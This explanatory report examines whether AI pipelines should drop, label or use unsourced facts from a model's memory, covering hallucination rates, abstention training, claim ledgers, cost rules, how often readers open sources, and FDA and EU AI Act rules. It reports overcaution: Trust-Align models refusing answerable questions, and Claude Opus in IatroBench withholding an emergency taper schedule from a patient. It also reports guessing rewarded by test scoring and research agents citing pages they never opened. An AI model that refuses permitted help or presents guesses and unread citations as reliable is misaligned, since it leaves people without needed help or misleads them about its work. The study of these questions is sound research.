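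A model's tendency to hold back can also change from one release to the next. On the older question set, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Fable 5 (67.2% against 65.4%) but had a higher hallucination rate (72.6% against 63.6%). These figures imply about 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones per 100 questions, so the net score did not change. With a penalty of 4 for wrong answers, the newer model would have scored worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Claude Opus 5 also guessed more than its predecessor, with its rate rising 14 points to 50%. A pipeline that relies on a model's own caution therefore needs retesting whenever the model changes.

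### What a strong memory means for dropping unsourced facts

Kang and colleagues argued for a strict policy using results from a weak generator, Qwen2.5-7B. Few of its guesses matched a deleted triple, so dropping them did little harm.

Suppose instead that the facts came from a model as reliable as Fable 5.2 on AA-Omniscience. Before any search, the odds that a stated fact is true would be 79 to 12, or about 6.6 to 1. In Kang and colleagues' collection, a failed search multiplies the odds by at least about 0.76, the smallest provenance gap. The probability that the fact is true would then be at least 83%, or odds of 5 to 1. Dropping every unsupported fact would discard at least five true facts for each false one, so it would make sense only if a false fact did at least five times as much harm as a true one did good.

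This estimate is rough because expert quiz questions differ from missing graph edges, and nobody has run TGComplete's comparison with a model this strong. The facts that a search fails to find may be obscure, and the model is less reliable on obscure facts. If a search of the whole web failed, the model's answer would be even less likely to be correct, and errors would still compound in answers that need several facts.

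A model with a better memory gets fewer unsourced facts wrong, but that doesn't help someone who has to check them. An auditor who receives 100 unsourced facts from such a model knows that about 13 may be wrong, but not which ones.

### Why training may favour guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces guessing to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to reproduce the patterns of a large body of text. Some facts, such as a person's birthday, follow no pattern and cannot be inferred from anything else about the person, so a model that has not learned the date cannot tell it from the 364 wrong ones.

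For facts of this kind, the researchers prove a lower bound on the error rate. Leaving out correction terms that are small for a large training set and a well-calibrated model, it is:

error rate ≥ share of training facts that appear exactly once

If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model can be expected to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This is because the number of facts that appear once can be used to estimate how many the text left out, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. A model could avoid these errors by always answering "I don't know", but it would then match its training text poorly.

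The second stage, post-training, is meant to correct such behaviour, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests work against this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular tests they reviewed graded this way. The incentive also applies to models with search, because guessing still scores better on average than abstaining when the search finds nothing.

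Their remedy is to state a confidence target *t* in each question and deduct *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. For a target of 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. Answering then has a positive expected score only if the model's chance of being right is above *t*. This is the cost rule with a gain of 1 for a right answer.

AA-Omniscience deducts one point for a wrong answer, so answering raises a model's expected score whenever it is more than 50% sure. A model that is 60% sure therefore gains on average by answering, even though the prompt asks it to answer only when confident. Some of Fable 5.2's wrong answers may be reasonable guesses under this scoring, but guessing at that confidence would be a poor choice in a pipeline where a false fact does serious harm.

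People's preferences may add to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that the human raters whose judgments guide post-training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

These arguments explain why guessing would be rewarded, but they do not measure how much guessing each incentive causes. Gemini 4's low rates show that guessing is not inevitable. Models also seem to have some of the information they need to hold back. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models can judge reasonably well how likely they are to be right on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions.

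### Training models to abstain

Thakur and colleagues ran three models trained to abstain, all built from small Qwen2.5 models, on the Minecraft questions with one search. Trust-Align, from 2025, trains a model on preferred and rejected answers so that it answers only from retrieved documents. Abstain-R1, from 2026, uses reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses, to train a model to respond that it doesn't know and state what information is missing.

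| Model | Unanswerable: admits ignorance | Answerable: attempts an answer | Answerable: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, before training | 35.7% | about 98% | 49.1% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% | 22.7% |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7% | 73.1% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 57.0% | about 96% | 57.9% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 42.7% | 24.5% |

The two approximate figures follow from the accuracy of each model over all questions and over those it attempted.

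Trust-Align made the models abstain far more often but did little to improve their choice of when to abstain. Per 100 answerable questions, the 3B model lost about 26 right answers and avoided about 28 wrong ones, while the 7B model lost about 33 and avoided about 20. On the questions they still attempted, both were about as accurate as before.

These models had learned to decline whenever the documents did not state the answer, which is close to what a strict provenance policy requires. But they also declined more than half of the answerable questions, even though the search had returned the passage behind the question in 91% of those cases. Missing sources therefore explain few of these refusals, and the models must often have abstained when they had the source.

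Abstain-R1 kept more of its accuracy, though much of its abstention came from its prompt. Given the same prompt, the untrained 3B model abstained on 75.7% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 75.9% of the answerable ones. Training raised the abstention rate by 12 points and lowered the attempt rate by about three, a much better trade-off than Trust-Align's. Even so, Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking abstained as often as the trained model and attempted more of the answerable questions (78.7%). Thakur and colleagues conclude that training moved these models along the existing trade-off between abstaining and answering without improving it. They note that neither method was designed for a setting where a model may use both documents and memory.

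## Can an unsupported fact be used with a label instead of being dropped?

A pipeline can use an unsupported fact if it labels both the fact and everything it derives from it. Labeling keeps true facts that a strict policy would discard. However, readers and models often fail to act on labels, so labels protect best when a program enforces them.

### Flagging instead of dropping

*EviSearch* (Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) compared the two policies directly. Its system reads reports of prostate cancer trials and fills in a 133-column table of treatments, patients, outcomes and side effects. For each value, a verifier reads the cited page and works out its own answer, then compares that answer with the value in the table.

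When the answers differ, one version of the system drops the value. The standard version can keep it, mark it as uncorroborated and send it to a human reviewer. In the dropping version, the verifier's rejections removed values from 2.1% of all cells, and 53% of those values were correct. In a table of 1,000 cells, that is about 11 correct values and 10 wrong ones. If a wrong value does much more harm than a correct one does good, dropping all 21 is still better than keeping them without a label. Flagging them can save the correct ones if someone checks the flagged values.

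The review queue also includes cells on which two extraction agents disagreed. The queue covers 15.6% of the table and contains 40% of the errors. Reviewing it would raise accuracy from 91.70% to 95.22%, compared with 93.00% for reviewing the same number of cells at random. These figures assume the reviewer corrects every error in the reviewed cells, which Ahuja and colleagues did not test with people. Their reviewers would also have a cited page to open, but a fact recalled from memory has no such page.

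### Four actions instead of two

In *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search* (September 2026), Zhou, Xu and colleagues propose a wider choice of actions for search engines that write answers from web pages. The paper deals with sources that support a claim but have a stake in it. For example, an answer might recommend a product based on a paid affiliate's review without mentioning the payment.

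The audit asks whether the source has a relevant relationship (*I*), whether the answer adopts its claim (*A*), whether the relationship matters (*M*) and whether the answer discloses it (*D*). Each value is 1 for yes, 0 for no or U for unknown. If all four are known, the answer omits something important when

*I* × *A* × *M* × (1 − *D*) = 1

If any value is unknown, the case stays unresolved. A search engine could then take one of four actions.

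| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| Pass | Uses the claim, without certifying that the publisher is independent |
| Contextualize | Keeps the claim and states the relationship, such as "according to a paid affiliate" |
| Review | Keeps the case open for someone to examine |
| Abstain | Withholds the answer under an explicit policy |

The paper calls these actions "proposed interfaces, not validated production controls". Its tests used synthetic records and showed only that the program follows its own rules. The paper's strict rule leaves 65 of the 81 possible combinations of values unresolved. A looser rule that clears a case as soon as one known value rules out an omission would leave 15. Nobody has measured these proportions on real searches, but the strict rule could create a lot of work for reviewers.

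### Keeping a ledger of claims

A pipeline can also keep a claim on record without asserting it. *RESEARCHLOOP* (Xia and Wang, 2026) does this for research papers written with AI. It uses a claim ledger, a file outside the model's conversation that lists each claim's required evidence, status and permitted scope. A program checks whether the evidence files exist. If they do not, the claim remains a hypothesis, plan, limitation, blocked claim or topic for future work.

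The ledger keeps blocked and contradicted claims so that later work can revisit them. For example, it blocked the claim that ResearchLoop reduces unsupported claims until Xia and Wang ran a controlled study. It then admitted the claim, but only for results from an automatic audit.

That study had a model write reports on 16 tasks, three times each. ResearchLoop lowered the share of unsupported claims from about 13.3% with ordinary prompting to about 4.9%, a drop of 8.43 percentage points. The evidence is weak (p = 0.081), and an earlier test with 225 runs found no effect from the evidence gate. The audit also counted a claim as supported if it referred to an existing file, table or result, even if that material didn't establish the claim. ResearchLoop made fewer claims overall, which may explain part of the improvement.

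A ledger needs separate labels for claims that evidence casts doubt on and claims that lack evidence. *FactReview* (2026), a system for checking claims in peer review, labels a claim "questioned" only if evidence supports a specific concern, and "unverified" if there is too little evidence to decide. Its standard for "supported" is adjustable. If four checks apply to a claim, the lenient setting requires at least one check to find sufficient evidence, the moderate setting three, and the strict setting all four.

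### Certifying part of an answer

The same medical passages may support a drug's dose limit, leave the advice on monitoring uncertain, and contradict a warning about who should avoid the drug. *Claim-Selective Certification for High-Risk Medical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Shao, 2026) describes a system that treats these claims separately.

The system scores each claim for support, conflict and limitation (whether the claim holds only under certain conditions). It states certified claims directly, states limited claims with their conditions, discloses conflicts and omits claims with too little support. Its rules vary with the question. For example, questions about pregnancy more often get conditional answers.

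Shao compared this with a simpler policy that used the same thresholds for every type of question. Coverage is the share of important claims selected, and risk is the share of selected claims not marked as supportable in the reference labels. The counts are calculated from the published rates.

| Set and policy | Coverage | Risk | Claims selected | Not supportable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development, claim-selective | 0.9618 | 0.0099 | 302 of 314 | 3 |
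| Development, same thresholds | 0.9873 | 0.0419 | 310 of 314 | 13 |
| Test, claim-selective | 0.9592 | 0.0261 | 306 of 319 | 8 |
| Test, same thresholds | 0.9592 | 0.0490 | 306 of 319 | 15 |

On the development set, the claim-selective policy had lower coverage, selecting eight fewer claims, but it selected two more supportable ones (299 against 297).

However, the reference labels were weak, derived from how Shao built the dataset and not from expert judgment. A human re-audit of 100 items confirmed only 73 of the labels. Of the 27 disagreements, 22 were over whether a claim needed conditions, one of the main distinctions the system is supposed to make.

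The choice of action also depended heavily on the kind of question. A rule that used only the question type and source type, without reading any evidence, chose the right overall action for 93.0% of the development questions. The full system was right for 92.0%, and for 83.4% when Shao shuffled the evidence between questions. No question in the main sets called for abstaining, so we can learn little from these results about facts that have no source.

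### When repair removes the answer

*ProvenanceGuard* (Alvarez, Rajan and colleagues, 2026) checks answers from medical agents that combine sources such as patient records and literature searches. Its verifier tests whether a source supports each claim and whether the answer names the right source. For example, an answer might cite a patient's chart for the claim that the drug empagliflozin reduced deaths. A trial report could support that claim but the chart would not, so the claim would be supported but labeled with the wrong source.

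One failed claim blocks the whole answer. A repair step then corrects the source, rewrites the claim or removes it, and the verifier checks the result. In a test of 281 answers, the verifier blocked 173, and all 173 passed after repair. But in 144 of them, the repair step replaced the unverified content with a fallback response that made no factual claim. Only 29 passed without this fallback.

The same verifier blocked the answers and judged the repairs, and a repair that makes no claims gives it nothing to reject. Its published rates imply that, out of 361 labelled claims, it blocked 138 of the 139 it should have blocked, but also 67 of the 222 supported ones. Results were better on a second benchmark, where only 2 of 59 repairs needed the fallback.

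A pipeline can also repair a doubtful claim by making it less specific. For example, *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) notes that Amelia Earhart was born on July 24, 1897, and a model with low confidence in the day could give only the month or the year. In the paper's method, the model writes increasingly vague versions of a claim and keeps the most specific one that passes a confidence threshold. Across different thresholds, this improved the balance between errors and retained information by up to 35.61% compared with deleting claims.

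The less specific claim may still lack a source, because the threshold uses the model's own confidence. It may also be too vague for the next step. "Cupertino is in a US time zone" is more likely to be true than "Cupertino is on Pacific time", but a pipeline can't use it to convert a time.

### What a conclusion inherits

Suppose a user asks what time it is in London when it is 9 a.m. at Apple's headquarters in January. The pipeline has sources for every fact it needs except Cupertino's time zone, which it fills in from the model's training and labels as unsupported.

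| Statement | Basis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| F1: Apple's headquarters are in Cupertino | Knowledge graph | Sourced |
| F2: Cupertino keeps Pacific time | Model's memory | Unsupported |
| F3: London is eight hours ahead of Pacific time in January | Retrieved passage | Sourced |
| C1: Apple's headquarters keep Pacific time | F1 and F2 | Unsupported, depends on F2 |
| C2: It is 5 p.m. in London | C1 and F3 | Unsupported, depends on F2 |

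The second inference, C2, looks well supported because F3 has a genuine source and the arithmetic is correct. A program that checked only this last step could label C2 "sourced" and hide its dependence on F2. C2 must instead take the weakest label among the premises it needs, which is the rule EG-VAR applies to its grades of evidence.

A grade alone doesn't tell an auditor what to check. The program should therefore also record the set *U* of unsupported facts behind each statement. For a conclusion drawn from premises *p* and *q*,

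*U*(conclusion) = *U*(*p*) ∪ *U*(*q*)

Here *U*(C2) is {F2}, so an auditor needs to find a source for only one fact. The set also shows when doubts accumulate. A conclusion that needs three recalled facts has the same grade as one that needs only one, but it has more ways to be wrong. Conditions accumulate too, so if a claim about a drug applies only to patients with healthy kidneys, any dose calculated from it has the same restriction.

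The pipeline can remove the label from C2 if it finds a source for F2 or a passage that establishes C1 without F2. If F2 proves false, the program can use the recorded sets to find C1 and C2 and withdraw them, unless they have other support.

Two annotators, who did not know which system had produced each answer, could verify only 6.7% of TGComplete's final answers and 5.0% of GoG's. Kang and colleagues attribute these low rates to inheritance, but that is probably not the whole explanation, because most of the correct answers in their logs had a path through real triples.

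### Do readers and models act on labels?

The case for labeling unsupported facts is that it keeps the true ones in the output and lets readers decide what to trust. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested how readers respond to a similar label in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw the model's uncertainty about the whole answer, another saw it for each reasoning step, a third saw it for each word, and a fourth saw no uncertainty.

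Word-level marks made participants agree with the model more often. Step-level marks, which are the closest to labels on single facts, made them less likely to search the web or open the links provided. None of the marks reliably improved accuracy. A label such as "no source found" might prompt more checking than a confidence score, but the study did not test one.

Models can also give weight to information that a label tells them to ignore. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, gave small models four-choice questions along with a suggested answer from a predictor of stated accuracy *r*. If the predictor's errors fall equally on the three wrong options, its suggestion should multiply the odds of that answer by

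3*r* ÷ (1 − *r*)

A suggestion with 25% accuracy should change nothing, and one with 0% accuracy must be wrong. Yet Qwen 3.5-2B and Gemma 4-E2B moved substantially towards the suggestion at both levels. In another test, explicit warnings not to trust a quoted passage weakened its influence but did not remove it.

Larger models may handle labels better. In LaunderBench, correct source labels stopped four larger models from presenting weakly sourced claims as established, but agents often lost the source information when they summarised their findings.

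Dropping a fact keeps it out of the context, so later steps cannot build on that entry. But the model may still recall the fact when it writes the answer, without a label. Dropping can also leave a useful record, as when EG-VAR abstains and reports the kind of claim it could not prove. In one case Ren describes, the same model without the proof checker gave a number that matched the reference answer only by coincidence, and nothing in its output revealed this.

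The case for labelling an unsupported fact is stronger when a program uses the label to send the fact to a reviewer or to track what depends on it. If the label is only a phrase in a prompt or a coloured mark on a screen, it is safer to drop a doubtful fact that many later steps would use. The pipeline can still keep the dropped fact in a ledger, outside the reasoning, and use it if a source turns up.

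## When should auditability outweigh coverage?

A pipeline should require a source when a false fact would do serious harm and someone is likely to use the source to catch it. If nobody checks the sources, the requirement can exclude many true facts while protecting very few people. Some researchers still want to require a source for every factual claim, whatever the stakes.

### A fixed rule or a trade-off

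*Position: The Data Provenance–Parametric Divide in Large Language Models*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), makes the strictest proposal. In factual settings, a system could make a claim only if identified evidence entailed it, and would otherwise have to abstain. One part of the system would draft claims and a separate part would authorise them. The paper bases this proposal on the claim that, as models learn from more machine-written text, their memory can no longer reliably show where a fact came from.

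The position paper also proposes a metric, the Parametric Leakage Ratio, for factual claims that reach the output without grounding. The name suggests that it measures the share of claims that are ungrounded, so an answer with 20 factual claims, 5 of them without entailing evidence, would have a ratio of 25%. On that reading, a system could reach zero by claiming almost nothing, and true and false unsourced claims would count the same. Even TGComplete, a policy built to favour provenance, is far from meeting the rule. Its ratio would be about 83% for the facts it admitted on CWQ with 40% deletion, because the independent judge found only 16.77% of them entailed.

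Kang and colleagues recommend TGComplete where auditability matters. They call it a "principled point" on the trade-off between recall on one side and precision and provenance on the other. They also leave open a less strict version, in which the pipeline could fall back on a low-confidence fact from the model's memory when retrieval fails.

### The harm done by withheld truths

Coverage matters because leaving out a true fact can also hurt people. The best measurements of this harm come from medicine. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used 100 real cases that doctors had referred to specialists by electronic message. A panel of 29 physicians rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm, and the study counted both harmful actions taken and helpful ones left out.

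Following the AI's recommendations directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to suggest a necessary test. Doing nothing risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so on this measure it was worse than following the worst system tested. This comparison overstates the harm of declining to answer, since a doctor who gets no answer will usually ask someone else.

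Four clinical tools that retrieve medical literature before they answer had the lowest error rates. This shows that a system can use sources and still leave out less than competing systems. It doesn't prove that retrieval caused the lower error rates, because the tools differ from general models in other ways.

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) scores dangerous statements and dangerous omissions separately. In one of its 60 scenarios, a patient who has taken the sedative alprazolam for three years has ten days of pills left and can't see a psychiatrist for six weeks. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures. In all five graded responses, Claude Opus described the danger and suggested ways to get a temporary prescription, but refused to give the patient a schedule for reducing the dose. When a psychiatrist asked about the same situation, Opus gave a schedule all five times. Its average omission score,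 on a scale from 0 to 4, was 2.0 with the patient and 0.2 with the psychiatrist.

The two versions also differed in wording, type of request and some clinical details, so the gap reflects the whole framing of the question, not just who was asking. Published guidance covers gradual reduction of these drugs, but no guideline validates the ten-day schedule in the benchmark's reference answer, which treats the schedule as an incomplete emergency measure. A strict provenance rule would therefore have allowed the general advice and blocked the emergency schedule, whether a patient or a psychiatrist was asking.

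Omissions are also easy for an evaluator to miss. A detailed evaluation found some harm from omission in 551 responses, and the benchmark's main judge model scored 477 of them as having none. Gringras traces this to the scoring instructions, which treat a refusal leniently if it refers the user to help. A developer who relies on such scores will see the errors that a strict policy prevents and overlook much of what it costs. (Gringras chose scenarios in which caution and helpfulness conflict, so these rates don't describe ordinary medical questions.)

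### What a check is worth

The cost rule for admitting a fact can be extended to include a checker. As before, *p* is the probability that the fact is true, *b* the gain from using a true fact and *L* the loss from using a false one. Let *d* be the chance that a checker catches a false fact before it does harm. The expected values are:

unsourced fact: *p* × *b* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

sourced fact: *p* × *b* − (1 − *p*) × (1 − *d*) × *L*

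This is an illustration and its numbers are invented. It assumes that checking is free, that a caught error costs nothing, that checkers never reject a true fact and that nobody catches an unsourced error. Leaving the fact out scores zero. With *p* = 0.9, *b* = 1 and *L* = 20, the results are:

| Fact | Chance of catching an error | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Unsourced | 0 | 0.9 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1 |
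| Sourced, with good checking | 0.8 | 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 20 = +0.5 |
| Sourced, but nobody checks | 0 | 0.9 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1 |

The fact is equally likely to be true in every row. With these numbers, the value of a sourced fact is 2*d* − 1.1, so using one is better than leaving it out only if checkers catch more than 55% of false facts.

The source changes the decision only when the loss *L* is between 9 and 45. Below 9, even the unsourced fact is worth using. Above 45, the sourced fact isn't worth using even when checkers catch 80% of errors. For a more reliable model, with *p* = 0.98, the range is 49 to 245. Sources therefore still matter with better models, but only for more serious errors.

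Each assumption makes a source look more valuable than it is. Checking takes time, and if that time is worth more than 0.5 per fact, the gain in the second row disappears. Checkers also reject true facts, and if they reject 20% of them, the value in the second row falls from 0.5 to 0.32. In a randomised study of 101 US generalist physicians, Wu and colleagues found that access to GPT-5.4 improved treatment plans, but the doctors frequently left out good recommendations from the model. Their plans still scored below those of many AI systems working alone.

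Some readers can also catch an error without a source. If they would catch half of the false facts on their own, and a source raises this to 80%, the source adds only 0.1 × 0.3 × 20 = 0.6 to the expected value, compared with 1.6 if they would otherwise catch none. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a study of trainee family doctors in Germany, participants often said that checking depended on what they already knew. One said that to notice a mistake, "I have to have a certain amount of knowledge." Sources should therefore help most when the reader doesn't know the answer but can understand the document.

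A source may also be useful even if nobody opens it, because a fact with an entailing source may be more likely to be true. If finding one raises *p* from 0.9 to 0.96, the fact is worth 0.96 − 0.04 × 20 = 0.16 without any checking. The size of the increase depends on the collection. In the one setting where Kang and colleagues directly compared correct and incorrect facts, finding a source didn't raise *p* at all.

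If saying nothing has a value of −2, as it might for a patient who is running out of pills, then using the unsourced fact is less harmful, at −1.1.

### Sourced steps and uncheckable answers

Attaching sources to individual facts doesn't necessarily let anyone check the final answer. In the blind test by Kang and colleagues, annotators could verify only 6.7% of TGComplete's answers and 5.0% of GoG's. The test used 120 cards, and the percentages are consistent with 4 and 3 verifiable answers out of 60. With samples of that size, the true rate could be about 3% to 16% for TGComplete and about 2% to 14% for GoG.

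Kang and colleagues report this as a negative result, and conclude that their policy improves the sourcing of single edges but not users' ability to verify answers. Their other results suggest this is because few of the facts that TGComplete admits have a passage that entails them, and close to a third of its correct answers on CWQ came straight from the model's memory. Users also can't fully verify a multi-step answer unless they can verify every step. If each step had an independent 17% chance of having a passage that establishes it, both steps of a two-step answer would have one only about 3% of the time.

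The cost rule depends on whether a checker can catch errors in the answers people act on. A reader who trusted every answer that couldn't be verified would catch few errors, while one who rejected them all would catch most errors but also throw away more than nine answers in ten, right or wrong. So in this test, the strict policy provided little of the benefit meant to justify it. It might do better in a pipeline that shows the user a complete chain of passages.

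### How often people open the sources

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) tracked the web browsing of 900 US adults during March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, a machine-written summary with cited sources that appears above the ordinary results. People clicked on a cited source in about 1% of visits to pages with a summary. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. They ended their browsing session on 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one.

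The study counted at most three cited links per summary, and many searches are too trivial to need checking. People might also behave differently when asked to judge an answer. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 students put questions to nine chat systems and evaluate the accuracy of the answers, with no instructions about references. The students clicked on references at a rate below 25% for every system, and at about 12% for ChatGPT, which had the highest engagement. Average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems whose references were often inaccurate.

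Surveys give higher figures because they record what people expect to do. In a UK study by the polling company Ipsos for online publishers, 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in a response. Reeves (2026) also reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that about a third of users saw no need to click if they completely distrusted the source, and about the same proportion if they completely trusted it. Citing a familiar source can therefore lead readers to skip the check that the citation was meant to encourage.

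People look more closely when more is at stake. The Decoder's *Google's AI answers are changing user behavior* describes research in which users scrolled further through summaries on health and finance than through those on coupons. In 38% of sessions with an AI Overview, they opened a second source, often a forum or a video.

The next table puts these rates into the illustration, with the generous assumption that anyone who opens a source finds the error.

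| Behaviour | Rate | Value of a sourced fact |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a source cited in an AI Overview | about 1% | −1.08 |
| Clicked a ChatGPT reference, students judging accuracy | about 12% | −0.86 |
| Say they would click a media link in ChatGPT | 26% | −0.58 |
| Opened a second source during an AI Overview session | 38% | −0.34 |
| Needed to break even | 55% | 0 |

None of the rates reaches the break-even point, but they come from members of the public and students. A pharmacist whose job is to check doses may do much better. Having more readers also raises the chance that someone catches an error. If 80 people read the same report and each has an independent 1% chance of catching a given error, there is about a 55% chance that at least one of them catches it. The correction protects only those who read the corrected version, and a private chat usually has just one reader.

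A system may cite a page without opening it, so a reader who clicks on the citation may be the first in the process to see the full page. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) counted how often research agents opened the links they cited. Two agents running on OpenAI models, Luna and Sol, opened 9–19% and 16–30% of them, depending on the set of questions. Claude Sonnet 5 opened 1.1–3.5% and Claude Opus 5.5 opened 0.2–2.3%. The agents may have read relevant extracts in their search results, which the study couldn't observe.

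### What US medical rules ask for

US law already favors medical software that is meant to let clinicians check its reasoning. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinical decisions can avoid regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that the software must be meant to let health professionals "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets the criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, non-binding guidance it issued on 29 January 2026.

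To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling explain the following in plain language:

- what the software is for, and for which users and patients
- which medical information it needs as input
- how the developers built and validated it, and on what data
- what is known and unknown about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected inputs

Two of the FDA's examples differ mainly in how much the doctor can see. One program ranks cancer drugs for a patient by analysing a database of clinical studies. It identifies the full study reports, summarises the strength of each study and points out the studies that most closely match the patient. This program meets the criterion. Another program ranks depression treatments in a similar way but doesn't meet the criterion, because it doesn't provide the full reports or identify the closest studies.

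A third program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and reported a summary of its performance. The large dataset may make its recommendations more accurate, but the program still fails because the doctor can't review them. The doctor can't tell which information the program took from the patient's record, whether the test cases were independent of the training cases, or which variables influenced the result.

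A program that fails the criterion is still allowed, but it counts as a medical device, which brings it under FDA oversight and may require clearance before sale. The FDA also says that software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device, so it can't rely on clinician review to avoid being classed as one.

Software for urgent decisions doesn't qualify for the exemption either. The FDA reasons that a clinician facing a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review the software's sources. Urgency also worsens automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. A program that detects sepsis and raises an alarm therefore counts as a device, even if it displays its sources. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes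 that the agency still hasn't said when a decision counts as time-critical.

In the illustration's terms, the FDA assumes that *d* is close to zero in an emergency. Safety then depends on a higher *p*, which requires testing the software before anyone uses it. With a loss of 20, the recommendation would have to be right more than 95% of the time.

### A reviewable basis and a citation for every claim

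The FDA's criterion and the ICML proposal overlap less than they seem to. The FDA wants a clinician to understand why the software recommended something for this patient, including the method, the inputs and what is missing. Citations wouldn't show much of that. Suppose a program recommends a drug dose and cites a genuine guideline after every sentence, but doesn't mention that the patient's kidney function was missing from the record. The doctor still can't judge the recommendation, despite the citations.

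Conversely, a program could explain its method, data and inputs clearly but include a background statement without a citation, such as what a common drug does. The ICML rule would block that statement, but the FDA's guidance doesn't require a reference for each sentence. The FDA does expect programs to identify the guidelines and studies behind a recommendation and, for drug information, to display the source prominently. It also warns against information overload and asks developers to put the most decision-relevant information first, which could be harder with a citation for every claim.

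Giving clinicians the basis for an answer doesn't ensure that they use it. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026), five hospital physicians rated answers to 50 clinical dilemmas from their own practice. Their satisfaction didn't correlate with the accuracy or relevance of the literature that the answers cited. The sample is too small to support much generalization about the profession, and the study didn't record whether the physicians opened the references. Still, the result is a reason to measure directly whether clinicians check sources instead of inferring it from their satisfaction.

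The details of a citation can be wrong as well. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, only 49.34% of the model's orthopaedic citations fully matched the records in PubMed, an index of medical papers. Some mismatches were probably trivial, since a typing error counted the same as a seriously wrong entry. But the study didn't test whether the papers supported the clinical claims, so the share of usable citations could also be lower than 49.34%.

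### A court case and a logging duty

Citations in a court brief are almost certain to be checked. In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers for a passenger suing an airline filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a decision was real, and it had said yes. The airline's lawyers looked for the decisions and couldn't find them. In June 2023 the federal judge, P. Kevin Castel, imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but he held lawyers responsible for the accuracy of what they file.

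An opposing lawyer has the skill and a strong reason to look up a cited case, and an exact citation makes the search quick. A fabricated case is therefore likely to be caught, and here the false citations exposed the error. A caught error in a court filing still harms whoever made it, so the assumption that caught errors are harmless clearly fails here, and the lawyers needed to check the citations before they filed.

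Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that providers and users can identify risks and monitor how the system operates. These logs needn't contain a source for each statement. A log could satisfy the requirement by accurately recording that a model supplied a fact from memory. The fact would still be unsupported, but an auditor would know which step to question.

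The logging duty doesn't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. In May, when the change was still provisional, Dumbris (2026) pointed out in *The EU AI Act Article 12 Deadline Just Moved* that it would delay the logging duty. AI systems in products that already fall under EU safety law, including medical devices, have until 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The European Commission must also specify which of the Act's requirements may be limited for some of these products, according to the *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

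| Rule | What it requires | Who checks, and when | Source for every factual claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML proposal | Evidence that entails each claim | The system, before output | Yes |
| FDA's fourth criterion | Purpose, inputs, method, validation and gaps | A clinician, before deciding | No |
| US court filings | Legal arguments that rest on real law | The lawyer before filing, then the opponent and judge | No, but cited cases must exist |
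| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Automatic records of events | Providers and users, during and after use | No |

Of these rules, only the ICML proposal requires a source for every stated fact. The legal rules apply to a decision, a filing or a system, and they allow uncited facts that nobody disputes.

### Conditions that favour each side

Five conditions do most to settle whether a pipeline should require a source.

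| Condition | Favours requiring a source | Favours using the fact without one |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an error | A false fact could injure someone or lose a case | A false fact wastes a few minutes |
| Reversibility | Nobody can undo the action, or the error will surface too late | A later step will test the fact, and the user can change course |
| Real checking | Someone has the time, skill and motive to open the source | Nobody will open it, and the fact is reliable enough for the stakes |
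| Other routes to the answer | The pipeline or user can get the answer another way | This is the only route, and silence does harm |
| Source coverage | The collection supports most true facts of this kind | The collection supports few of them |

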